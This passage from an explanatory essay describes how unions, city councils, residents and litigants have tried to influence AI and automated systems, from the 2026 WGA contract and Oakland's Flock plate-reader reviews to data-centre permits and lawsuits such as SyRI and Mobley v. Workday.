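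Private models are a realistic case, since in 2024 the studio Lionsgate announced a partnership with the AI company Runway to train a model on Lionsgate's film library for the studio's own use. According to Bleeding Cool, Disney said that its Sora deal did not allow OpenAI to train on Disney's properties. If so, the new clause would probably not have covered that deal, which had made licensing the Guild's main concern about AI.

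The Guild accepted so little on AI partly because its health fund was running out of money. In 2025 the fund took in $219.8 million and paid out $281.7 million. The studios agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more over the life of the contract, WGA reports. In return, the Guild accepted a term of four years instead of three, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, one of its chief negotiators, told TheWrap before the talks that negotiating less often during a period of significant change was "exactly the wrong lesson" to draw from 2023.

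Just over 90% of the writers who voted approved the contract. The WGA's announcement (2026) does not list the AI clause among the gains. The far-left World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) called the writers' and actors' contracts a betrayal by union officials. A kinder explanation is that a union has to use the same strike threat for everything its members need, and these members needed health insurance.

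### Actors and directors

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023 and won a different kind of right. Its film and television contract covers about 160,000 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hollywood, Pro Sports Union Talks Primed to Rally Labor in 2026*. A studio generally needs an actor's own consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use, before it makes or uses a digital replica of her, and it must pay her. An actor can therefore refuse a particular use of her face or voice, whereas a writer usually can't stop a studio from licensing her script. But a studio that wants to replace actors with a synthetic performer that resembles nobody in particular only has to notify the union and bargain over payment.

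The directors' union settled in 2023 without a strike. It won mainly consultation on AI and meetings about pay for training, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*. The comparison suggests that striking helped the writers and actors, although the three unions also had different priorities.

### What the writers' leverage depended on

The writers could stop production, and studios that had refused to negotiate over AI gave in after a strike of almost five months, during which the writers lost their income. Most people affected by AI systems cannot make a similar threat. Job applicants and welfare claimants, for example, have no work to withhold from the employers that reject them or the offices that score them.

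Even a strong union can threaten to strike only at intervals, because US contracts normally rule out strikes while they are in force. The Guild's next chance comes in May 2030, and studios may need writers less by then. A strike hurts a studio only while it cannot get acceptable scripts elsewhere, so better AI models would weaken the Guild's threat when its members most needed protection. The copyright rule on human authorship may then protect them more than the contract does.

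The contract also does not bind AI developers. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) gives Hollywood writers as an example of people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with them. The paper describes participation as a ladder on which people must first be informed, then able to consent, and only then have real agency. The 2026 clause puts writers on the first rung, and only for some licences. To influence developers, the Guild has to persuade studios, courts or legislators. In October 2026, for instance, it filed legal briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

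### Why freelancers can rarely bargain together

Screenwriters move from project to project like freelancers, but the National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1938 that they were employees, over the studios' objections. Most novelists and illustrators are independent contractors, whom the National Labor Relations Act does not cover. Competition law treats each as a separate business. If 500 illustrators agree to refuse work from any publisher that pays less than a set fee for AI training, a court may treat them as a cartel under the Sherman Act of 1890. Congress has exempted unions from this law, but courts have generally limited the exemption to employees.

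In 1990 the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the government paid to defend poor people. The lawyers had jointly refused new cases until their fees went up, and the Court held that this was illegal price-fixing. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* describes the screenwriters' strike as a stand for fair treatment, but the book authors the Guild represents could not safely strike against their publishers. Authors usually keep their copyright, so each can refuse to let AI companies train on their work, but they have to negotiate individually.

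Some courts may let independent contractors act together over pay. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly demand higher pay and refuse to race, even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labour. That reasoning would help an illustrator hired by the day more than one who licenses finished drawings. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view in a January 2025 policy statement, but the statement does not bind courts or prevent companies from suing.

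The first of three main proposals for change is to classify more freelancers as employees. The Protecting the Right to Organize Act would do this for the purposes of union bargaining. The House of Representatives has passed it twice, but the Senate never has. Many freelancers object that clients would drop them. California applied a similar test to employment law more broadly from 2020 and limited freelance journalists to 35 pieces a year for each publication. Some publishers stopped hiring Californians, and the state removed the limit within a year. The federal bill is narrower, so its effect would probably be smaller.

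Another approach is to keep freelancers independent but exempt them from competition law. The 2023 version of the Protect Working Musicians Act, a proposed bill, would let independent musicians bargain jointly with large streaming services and AI developers. Unlike the screenwriters' contract, the resulting agreements could bind developers directly. Opponents of exemptions warn that sellers who set prices together charge customers more, and that well-paid professionals would demand the same exemption.

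Legislators can answer much of this objection by protecting only small sellers who face large buyers. The European Commission similarly said in 2022 that it would not act against collective agreements between self-employed people without staff and companies with at least ten workers or more than €2 million in turnover. This allows freelancers to bargain but does not oblige companies to negotiate with them.

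States can also set up and supervise bargaining, which can exempt it from federal competition law. Massachusetts voters approved such a system for ride-hailing drivers in 2024, and California passed a law for them in 2025. Critics expect higher fares. For artists and writers, the greater drawback is that each occupation may need its own law and officials to supervise its agreements. None of these proposals would help people who sell nothing to the organisation that uses AI on them, such as motorists whose number plates a police camera reads.

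## Local votes on police surveillance technology and data centres

Motorists can vote for the council that pays for their own city's police cameras, though they have no contract to negotiate with the police. In Oakland, California, the police may not buy or use a new surveillance technology until the council approves it at a public meeting. Local governments have similar power over data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their models, because a company usually needs local permission to build one.

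### How Oakland's ordinance works

By early 2021 at least 25 American local governments had laws on police surveillance technology. Many of these laws borrowed from a model law that the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, proposed in 2016. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL, almost all of them require elected officials to approve purchases of the technology. Several let people sue over violations, and three provide for courts to exclude evidence the police obtained unlawfully.

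Oakland passed its ordinance in 2018. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) covers tools that collect or analyse information about identifiable people, such as number-plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that monitors social media.

The police must notify the Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of residents, before they seek money for a new technology. The police then write two public documents, an impact report and a use policy. The impact report explains how the technology works, what it costs, how it might affect civil rights, which alternatives the police considered and what went wrong elsewhere. The use policy sets out who may use the technology and for what, how long the city keeps the data, and who else may see it.

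The commission discusses both documents at a public meeting and advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If the commission gives no advice within 90 days, the police can go to the council without it. The council then holds a public hearing and may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will protect civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The police must wait for this approval except in emergencies and at some very large events.

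Every year the police must report on each approved technology, including its costs, its results and any complaints. The council then reconsiders its decision. If it withdraws approval, the police must stop using the technology.

Any person can ask a court to enforce the ordinance or a use policy. People whose data the city obtained or shared unlawfully can claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. If they win, the city also pays their legal fees. New York's Local Law 144 gives rejected job applicants none of these rights.

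But the commission can only advise. A judge can check far more easily whether the council held a hearing than whether the benefits outweigh the costs. The final decision is political, and some of the people with most at stake cannot vote for the council, including immigrants who are not citizens and drivers from the next town.

### Face recognition and plate readers in Oakland

In 2019 Oakland banned its staff from using face recognition. According to CityLab (2019), neither Oakland's police nor San Francisco's were using it when their cities considered bans. A ban is easiest before a police force comes to rely on the technology. In 2021 Oakland extended its ban to other ways of identifying people at a distance, and to software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

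Plate readers have been much harder to refuse. Oakland's come from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. The cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software checks its plate against lists of wanted vehicles. The police keep the data for 30 days, so they can also look up where a car has been.

The council approved money for the cameras in October 2023 and a use policy in July 2024, after the commission had reviewed the policy. In 2025 the police asked for a new $2.25 million contract. The contract would have kept the existing cameras, added 40 to 50 that officers could steer remotely, and let residents and businesses connect their own cameras, according to *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), an Oakland Review of Books interview with a local council-watcher.

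Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that the commission voted 4–2 against the plan and that many residents feared federal immigration agencies would get the data. Two commissioners resigned soon afterwards. Local News Matters reports that they objected to the commission's and the council's growing emphasis on mass surveillance. One of them, the former chair Brian Hofer, sued the city.

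More than 100 people signed up to speak when the plan reached a council committee in November, and most opposed it. The committee split 2–2, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). A month later the full council approved the plan 7–1, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

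The opponents lost the vote, but they seem to have influenced the terms of use. At the council's direction, the police drafted a stricter use policy that specifically forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement and requires two-step approval before another agency gets access.

In August 2026 the city had still not signed the contract, so the police kept their old cameras but got none of the additions. The council's vote allows officials to sign but does not oblige them to. Oakland Review of Books could find nobody who knew why the contract was still unsigned.

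### What the yearly report contains

The police's report on 2025 is in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026).

| Oakland's plate readers in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cameras | 290 |
| Plate readings | 638.7 million |
| Alerts | 1.1 million |
| Arrests | 162 |
| Guns recovered | 51 |
| Vehicles recovered | 174 in one place, 25 in another |

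That is about one arrest for every 3.9 million readings. The cameras record everyone so that detectives can search for a few people later, so this ratio doesn't show that they are useless. But the report doesn't estimate how many of the 162 people the police would have caught without the cameras. More than half of the alerts were for stolen cars or plates, and the police had switched off notifications for these because they had too few officers to respond.

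The police also audited 496 of their own searches. Every search listed a crime, and 98% had a case number. But the software makes officers choose a crime from a menu before they can search, so the audit mostly shows that they filled in the form.

In June 2026 the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission endorsed the report 5–0. The commission's draft minutes record no question about the two figures for recovered vehicles. The police had written that they knew of no violations, but the agenda for the commission's next meeting included allegations that a regional intelligence centre had violated state law by accessing Flock data.

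This vote was typical. At its April and June meetings, the commission considered ten annual reports, on technologies from drones to phone-unlocking tools, and recommended that the council accept all ten. The minutes record no discussion of four of them. In one case, the commission did strike out a police request to change vendors. The technologies may all deserve approval, but the commission may also have been less inclined to object because it had just lost two of its critics.

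### What happened in other cities

No national count of refusals seems to exist, so it is hard to say how often these laws stop a technology. Studies of compliance have found problems that would make review less useful. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) found that Seattle city employees sometimes did not realise that the surveillance technologies they were describing relied on algorithms. New York City requires its police to publish policies on surveillance technology but not to get the council's approval. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police criticised these policies as too general, partly because one policy could cover several technologies.

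Voters can also weaken the rules. In March 2024, San Francisco voters allowed police to use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval.

### San Diego's 300 technologies

San Diego installed streetlights that were supposed to save energy and count traffic. They also had cameras, which the police used in investigations without telling the public, according to KPBS (2024). After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off, and a coalition of residents' groups helped write an ordinance much like Oakland's.

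The police asked for changes at the last minute. The council voted 5–4 to exempt officers working on federal task forces and to limit the legal fees that a successful plaintiff could recover, Voice of San Diego reports. The San Diego Reader gives the limit as $15,000. A serious lawsuit against a city can cost far more than that, so the limit makes it harder for residents to find a lawyer.

San Diego's ordinance took effect in 2022 and gave the city one year to get approval for technologies it already used. The city had about 300, and each required a community meeting in each of the nine council districts. When the council debated an extension, it heard that this meant about 2,700 meetings a year. The chair of the city's Privacy Advisory Board said that none of the 300 had completed the process, according to StateScoop. In August 2023 the council extended the deadline from one year to four,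 according to its *Ordinance O-21762*.

Oakland has a better system for reviewing technologies already in use. Its commission ranks them by their danger to civil liberties, and staff must submit at least one a month, starting with the worst. At that minimum pace, however, 300 technologies would take 25 years. A city therefore has to leave some technologies out of review, and the dispute is over which ones to leave out.

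In early 2024 the council exempted security cameras at public facilities. It also exempted a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can access, according to Courthouse News. Nine public meetings about a library's cameras would be excessive. The database exemption is harder to justify, because many residents wanted to discuss access by federal agencies. EFF, a digital rights group, called the changes a "stunning reversal".

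In San Diego, new police technology that still falls under the ordinance needs review by the board and a council vote (Axios, *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved*, 2026). Plate readers had gone through this process, and the city had a contract with Flock. Around 1 October 2026, the ACLU's local branch and PANA, a group that represents refugees and immigrants, asked a state court to end the city's plate-reader contracts (Daylight San Diego, *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego*, 2026). Three weeks later, a council committee backed cancelling the Flock contract (McWhinney, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*, 2026).

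On 16 November the full council voted unanimously to end the contract. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a reposted television report, adds that several members had changed their minds around the time of a new scandal, in which a police officer was suspected of using the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. The lawsuit, the scandal and years of campaigning all came before the vote, so nobody can say how much the ordinance contributed.

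### Cities that gave up their plate readers

San Diego was one of many. Oakland North reports that NBC had counted eight cities that had paused or cancelled Flock contracts by November 2025, and that more followed in 2026.

Several councils did not renew their contracts for Flock license-plate readers. Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 in August to stop using the cameras after weeks of study and public comment (Green, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*, 2026). New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave notice in October that it would not renew (Bianchi, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*, 2026). Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract expire on 25 December (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026). The council in Albany, California, also turned down a replacement network with fewer cameras from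 another company, Motorola (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026).

Other cities voted to end their contracts. Newburgh, New York, did so after months of emotional argument, according to *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract* (Guerra, 2026). *Santa Ana Shuts Down Flock Cameras* (Elattar, 2026) reports that Santa Ana was the first city in Orange County, California, to cancel. Mountain View, also in California, acted after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to search its data without its police knowing.

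These cases are easy to find because they make the news, but Flock works with thousands of police agencies and most renewals attract little attention. Some councils have heard the same objections and kept the cameras. Alameda County, which includes Oakland and Albany, voted 3–2 to extend its contract (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). San Francisco will reconsider its contract in February 2027. Its mayor and other officials say the cameras have reduced crime (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

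A council can end a contract without a surveillance ordinance because it already controls the city's spending. The contract's expiry date helps residents a great deal because it forces a decision at a known time, and the cameras are removed if the council takes no action. An ordinance adds published information, a hearing and a right to sue, and it matters most before the first purchase.

Surveillance can continue after a contract ends. In El Cerrito, California, Flock's cameras were still standing after the deadline for removing them, according to *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline* (Bailey, 2026). In Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera after the police had ordered it shut down, and the police learned of this from a member of the community, according to recommendations published by the City of Berkeley (2026). Neighbouring governments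 also make their own decisions, so a driver from Albany may still pass Flock cameras a few miles away.

### Permits for data centres

A company that plans a data centre often needs the local government to rezone the land, approve the site or supply water. If the council refuses or delays, the company cannot build there. Residents can object to the noise, the demand for water or the effect on electricity bills without having to prove that an AI system has harmed them.

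Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, estimated that opponents blocked US projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects over the following three months. These totals use the announced value of whole projects, so a short delay to a very large one adds billions. It is also hard to know whether a project stopped because of its opponents or because the company had lost interest.

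Some individual cases are clearer, such as two data centre proposals that each needed a majority of the local council. The council of Chandler, Arizona, rejected one 7–0 in December 2025. Google withdrew the other, in Indianapolis, in September 2025, just before a council vote it was likely to lose.

Some governments have adopted moratoriums, which temporarily stop them from considering data centre applications. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Members of Congress have proposed a national moratorium on certain new data centres until their effects have been assessed, according to *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB).

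In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a ballot measure that requires a public vote before the city grants large tax incentives of the kind it had given a large data centre for OpenAI. The data centre was already under construction, so the measure came too late to affect it.

### Turning a permit into a contract

The threat that a project will be refused also gives residents bargaining power. In a community benefits agreement, a company makes promises to local groups, which usually agree in return to support the project or stop opposing it. The agreement is a contract, so the groups that signed it can sue if the company breaks its promises.

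The best-known model comes from property development. In 2001 a coalition of residents' groups and unions in Los Angeles signed an agreement with the company planning a hotel and entertainment district around the Staples Center arena. The company promised at least $1 million for parks and $25,000 a year for five years towards residents' parking permits. It also agreed to reserve a fifth of the new homes for people on lower incomes and to aim for a living wage in 70% of the permanent jobs. The city included these terms in its own agreement with the company, so it could enforce them too.

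An agreement on a data centre could set a noise limit at the nearest house, a yearly limit on water use, and a payment for each breach. These precise terms are much easier to enforce than a promise to be a good neighbour. IHRB supports such agreements but warns that they depend on a community's bargaining power and capacity to negotiate. A small town may have only one part-time lawyer to negotiate with the company's legal team.

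Lack of information is another difficulty, because residents can hardly negotiate a limit on a data centre's water use without knowing how much it uses. IHRB writes that technology companies successfully lobbied for EU rules that keep information about the energy and water use of individual data centres from nearby communities.

### What a permit cannot decide

A land-use decision must be based on how the land will be used. A council can refuse a data centre because it would be too loud or use too much water. If it refused because a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, the company could probably overturn the decision in court. A council also has no practical way to set conditions on how a model behaves, because the permit applicant often rents its computers to other companies, and a model trained in one town can run in many others.

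A project that a city rejects may also be built elsewhere, or even on the same site. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data centre access to the city's water. But the site lay outside the city limits, and the surrounding county had already approved the rezoning, so the company kept the site and switched to a cooling system that uses far less water. The council's vote did not stop the project, but it probably saved a good deal of water in a desert region.

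If enough places refuse data centres, computing power could become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow AI development as a whole. This would be real but crude influence over AI companies. It would delay a medical model as much as a surveillance system, and it would not give anyone a say in how either works.

US states can remove even this power, because local governments get their authority over land from the state. In 2025 West Virginia exempted data centres that the state certifies as "high impact" from local rules on zoning, noise and lighting. Supporters wanted to attract investment to a poor state, and a data centre can bring tax revenue to people far beyond the town where it is built, which is a fair argument for giving the state a share in the decision. But the law leaves neighbours without a local vote, and without the threat of refusal they have little bargaining power to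 get a quieter building.

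## Lawsuits by people subject to automated decisions

Residents who lose a local vote, or never get one, can still go to court. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, software that searched linked government records for signs of welfare fraud. In the United States, rejected job applicants are suing Workday, a company that sells screening software to employers. Their case is almost four years old and has not reached trial.

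### How SyRI flagged people

SyRI is the Dutch abbreviation for "system risk indication". Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to link their files on residents and look for discrepancies. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law allowed 17 categories of data, including data on work, tax and housing. The judges found it hard to imagine personal data that would fall outside these categories.

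SyRI's secret "risk model" gave people points for suspicious facts in the records, and more points the less likely the fact was. For example, a welfare recipient might get points because the tax authority knew of a savings account that the city did not. If her points reached a fixed threshold, an analyst at the labour inspectorate checked for false hits. The minister then sent the remaining cases to the participating agencies as "risk reports", which they could use to start an investigation. Nobody had to tell her about the report, which could stay on file for two years. The government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts, including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem.

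### Who could sue over SyRI

In March 2018 four civil society organisations, the National Client Council and two writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI. The trade union confederation FNV later joined them. Dutch law lets an organisation sue on behalf of other people if its articles of association cover their interests and it actually promotes those interests. The court accepted all four organisations on this basis, so none had to find a person whom SyRI had flagged. Three defend human rights or privacy in general, and the fourth represents psychotherapists and their patients.

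The court rejected the two writers' claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. The state did not notify people when it processed their data, so hardly anyone could have shown this. A case brought by individuals alone might well have failed before the judges examined the system.

The National Client Council also failed. It represents people on benefits when the government consults them about welfare policy, but it is not a legal person and no statute lets it sue. The court contrasted it with works councils, which a statute does allow to sue.

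### Why secrecy decided the SyRI case

The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with people's private lives only if the interference is lawful and necessary for a legitimate purpose. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the state had to justify it. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the state should use new technology to do it.

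But the state refused to disclose the risk model, even to the judges, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said SyRI was only a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but the court said it could not check this. The court also could not check whether anybody had properly tested the indicators, or whether the model singled out people who were poor or had an immigrant background.

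The judges found a risk that SyRI could discriminate and no way to establish whether the state had that risk under control, but they did not find that it had discriminated. They also objected that no independent body reviewed in advance whether a project needed all the data it combined.

The state's worry about evasion was reasonable, because someone who knows that renting several garages raises her score can put one in her brother's name. But the court did not insist on publication and left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for secrecy. An independent expert could presumably have examined the model in confidence.

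In SyRI, secrecy hurt the state because the state had to justify its system. In most discrimination cases the plaintiff has to prove the harm, so secrecy usually helps the defendant.

### What the SyRI order left in place

The court declared that the SyRI rules did not bind the four organisations or the people they represent, and the state did not appeal. But the judges refused to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected. They also left in force section 64 of the same act, a more general rule that lets agencies share data to fight fraud.

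Similar projects continued. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how journalists used a freedom-of-information request to find one in Overvecht, a low-income part of Utrecht, and then found that agencies had singled out dozens of other poor neighbourhoods. The risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Legal experts, including members of the coalition that had sued over SyRI, considered the project a slightly adapted version of the same system. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment (2023) confirmed in a letter to parliament that the partnership of agencies that ran these projects relied on section 64.

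In that November 2023 letter, ministers announced that the partnership would continue its existing neighbourhood projects but start no new ones while it rewrote its privacy assessment. The existing projects had ended by November 2024. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Onderzoeken uitgevoerd ten behoeve van de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) adds that outside reviewers had found too few measures against discrimination.

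The partnership gave up the neighbourhood approach in 2025, five years after the judgment. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's internal memo *Nota Kamerbrief vernieuwde koers en nieuwe naam LSN* (2025) attributes this to a lack of support among the agencies, and mentions that the approach had drawn media attention and questions in parliament.

Meanwhile, a new law had given other partnerships a basis for combining data. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four partnerships that deal with matters such as organised crime and money laundering, and took effect in March 2025. In Privacy First's *'Big Brother law' dangerous recipe for series of new benefits scandals*, the SyRI coalition had urged the Senate to reject the law, arguing that people would be unable to challenge suspicions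 kept secret from them. The coalition's earlier court victory did not stop the law, because the judgment applied only to one set of rules and parliament could still pass others.

OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* asks whether Dutch court wins of this kind achieve much. "Hollow" seems too harsh for SyRI, since the government lost its legal basis for the system and journalists could measure later projects against the judgment. But the organisations that won had to keep watching for years, and they found out that the practice had continued only with the help of reporters who had documents.

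### Can a software vendor be liable for discrimination?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

American laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday said it was none of these, because it only supplied software and its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, but let Mobley argue that it was an agent. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no recruiter had read his application.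 A spreadsheet vendor would not be an agent merely because a recruiter used its software to sort applicants, since the recruiter would still decide whom to reject.

The court ruled only on whether the claim was legally possible, and Mobley still has to prove the facts. The ruling matters to applicants because a successful suit against the vendor could change a tool that hundreds of employers use. New York's bias audit law, by contrast, puts its duties on employers, so an applicant rejected by 100 of them would have to pursue each one.

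### The 15,000 applicants in Mobley v. Workday

Four other applicants over 40 joined Mobley. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let the group notify other people who might have the same age discrimination claim. In this kind of collective action, people become plaintiffs only if they sign up.

Workday objected that its tools worked differently for each employer and that the applicants had different qualifications. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Judge Lin answered that the applicants challenged one policy, Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. She reasoned that they shared the injury of losing the chance to compete on equal terms, whether or not they would have got the job.

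Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for the ruling was low at this stage, and that judges look much more closely at the evidence after the two sides have exchanged it. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb.

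In June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California law, and in July she refused to let the company immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can sue over a hiring practice's unintended effects on older people (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

The closer look at the evidence began on 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of people. The result of a class action can cover people who never signed up, unlike that of a collective action. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

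Workday's best argument is that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the 15,000. Employers choose whether to turn on these features, and applicants cannot see whether they did. Under one plan in the court file, people only had to know that they had been over 40 when they applied through Workday, and an administrator would then check whether the employer had used the AI.

Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected. It would be more useful to compare how older and younger applicants fared where the features were on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the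 software caused the rejections. The plaintiffs have persuaded a judge that a vendor can be liable, but they may lose because they lack data on applicants' ages.

### How plaintiffs get evidence

In American lawsuits, a process called discovery lets each side compel the other to hand over relevant documents and data, and question its witnesses under oath. If the material is secret, the judge can restrict access to lawyers and experts. A plaintiff normally gets discovery only after persuading the judge that her claim is plausible, using what she already knows, which may be little more than a rejection email. Even then, she cannot obtain data that nobody collected.

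Courts in continental Europe usually order much less disclosure, as the SyRI organisations found when they asked for the risk models. People in the EU can instead use the GDPR to request their data before they sue. If a decision about them was fully automated and had serious consequences, they can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check worked. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and the company objected that this would reveal trade secrets. An Austrian court found a breach, but the office responsible for enforcement declined to act because it thought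 the customer had received enough information.

The EU judges held that the company must explain, briefly and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough. The company might instead tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a customer could learn that three years at her current address instead of one would have raised her score above the limit.

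If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law may not impose a general rule against access to trade secrets. This procedure would have avoided the problem in SyRI, where even the judges did not see the disputed information.

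The ruling helps a person find a mistake in her own case more than it helps her prove discrimination, because she would need results for many people to show that a credit score treats migrants worse. The right to an explanation under this ruling covers only decisions that are effectively automated, unlike the one in the AI Act. But in the earlier SCHUFA case, the EU court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The scoring company must then give the explanation, even though another company refused the loan.

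### What the Uber and Ola drivers received

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had already tested these rights in the Netherlands, where both companies had offices responsible for drivers' data. Most of the drivers worked in Britain. Some wanted to know how software allocated rides and set their pay, and others had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. In 2021 a lower court refused much of what they asked for, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them.

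Uber argued that its staff reviewed the fraud cases, so the decisions were not automated. The court found no proof that this review was much more than symbolic. It also ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' "earnings profiles" and the scores that estimated how likely they were to commit fraud. Both companies invoked trade secrets. The judges accepted that these deserved some protection, but held that drivers were still owed an explanation of decisions that affected their income. The companies also complained that the drivers were misusing a privacy right to build a case for their union, but the court did not consider that an abuse.

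The drivers still had difficulty getting the information. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber had not given two of the dismissed drivers enough information, and held that it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day. The daily penalty was four times the one in the MetLife case in France, but Uber could afford it, and the two drivers had been asking for three years. An explanation also does not restore an account, so a driver who learns that the software mistook a shared phone for fraud may need another lawsuit to get her work back.

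### Houston's secret teacher scores

The public schools in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program developed by the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results. The school district used low scores to justify dismissing teachers, but SAS kept the method secret and the district did not check the scores. In 2014 the teachers' union and several teachers sued the district.

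The US Constitution forbids public bodies to take away certain jobs without "due process", meaning a fair procedure. The teachers successfully argued that they could not defend themselves against scores they had no way to check, so they did not need to prove that any score was wrong. Their expert had limited access to the program under a confidentiality order and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake, because changing one teacher's score could change everybody else's.

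In May 2017 a federal judge rejected the teachers' other claims but let this one go to trial. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but reasoned that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards legal fees.

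The lawsuit was not the only pressure on the district, whose board had already failed to renew the SAS contract in 2016, but the settlement also covered future programs of the same kind. As in SyRI, the plaintiffs did not need access to the secret model, because the law required the public body to be able to defend its decision. This approach works against governments, but a private employer that uses an unverifiable score owes its staff no constitutional due process.

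### What a lawsuit costs and what it can stop

| Case | Began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | 2014 | Settlement, October 2017 |
| SyRI | March 2018 | Court set the rules aside, February 2020 |
| Uber and Ola drivers | 2020 | Appeal rulings, April 2023 |
| Mobley v. Workday | February 2023 | Undecided; hearing in March 2027 |

No court suspended any of these systems while the case was pending. A French works council can often get AI tools switched off until its consultation ends, but people who sue over a decision usually remain subject to it until they win, and by then a teacher, for example, may have changed careers. Someone also has to be willing to sue. Most of the 15,000 applicants in the Workday case would probably never have sued on their own, because one rejection is worth little in damages and an expert witness can cost more than a year's salary.

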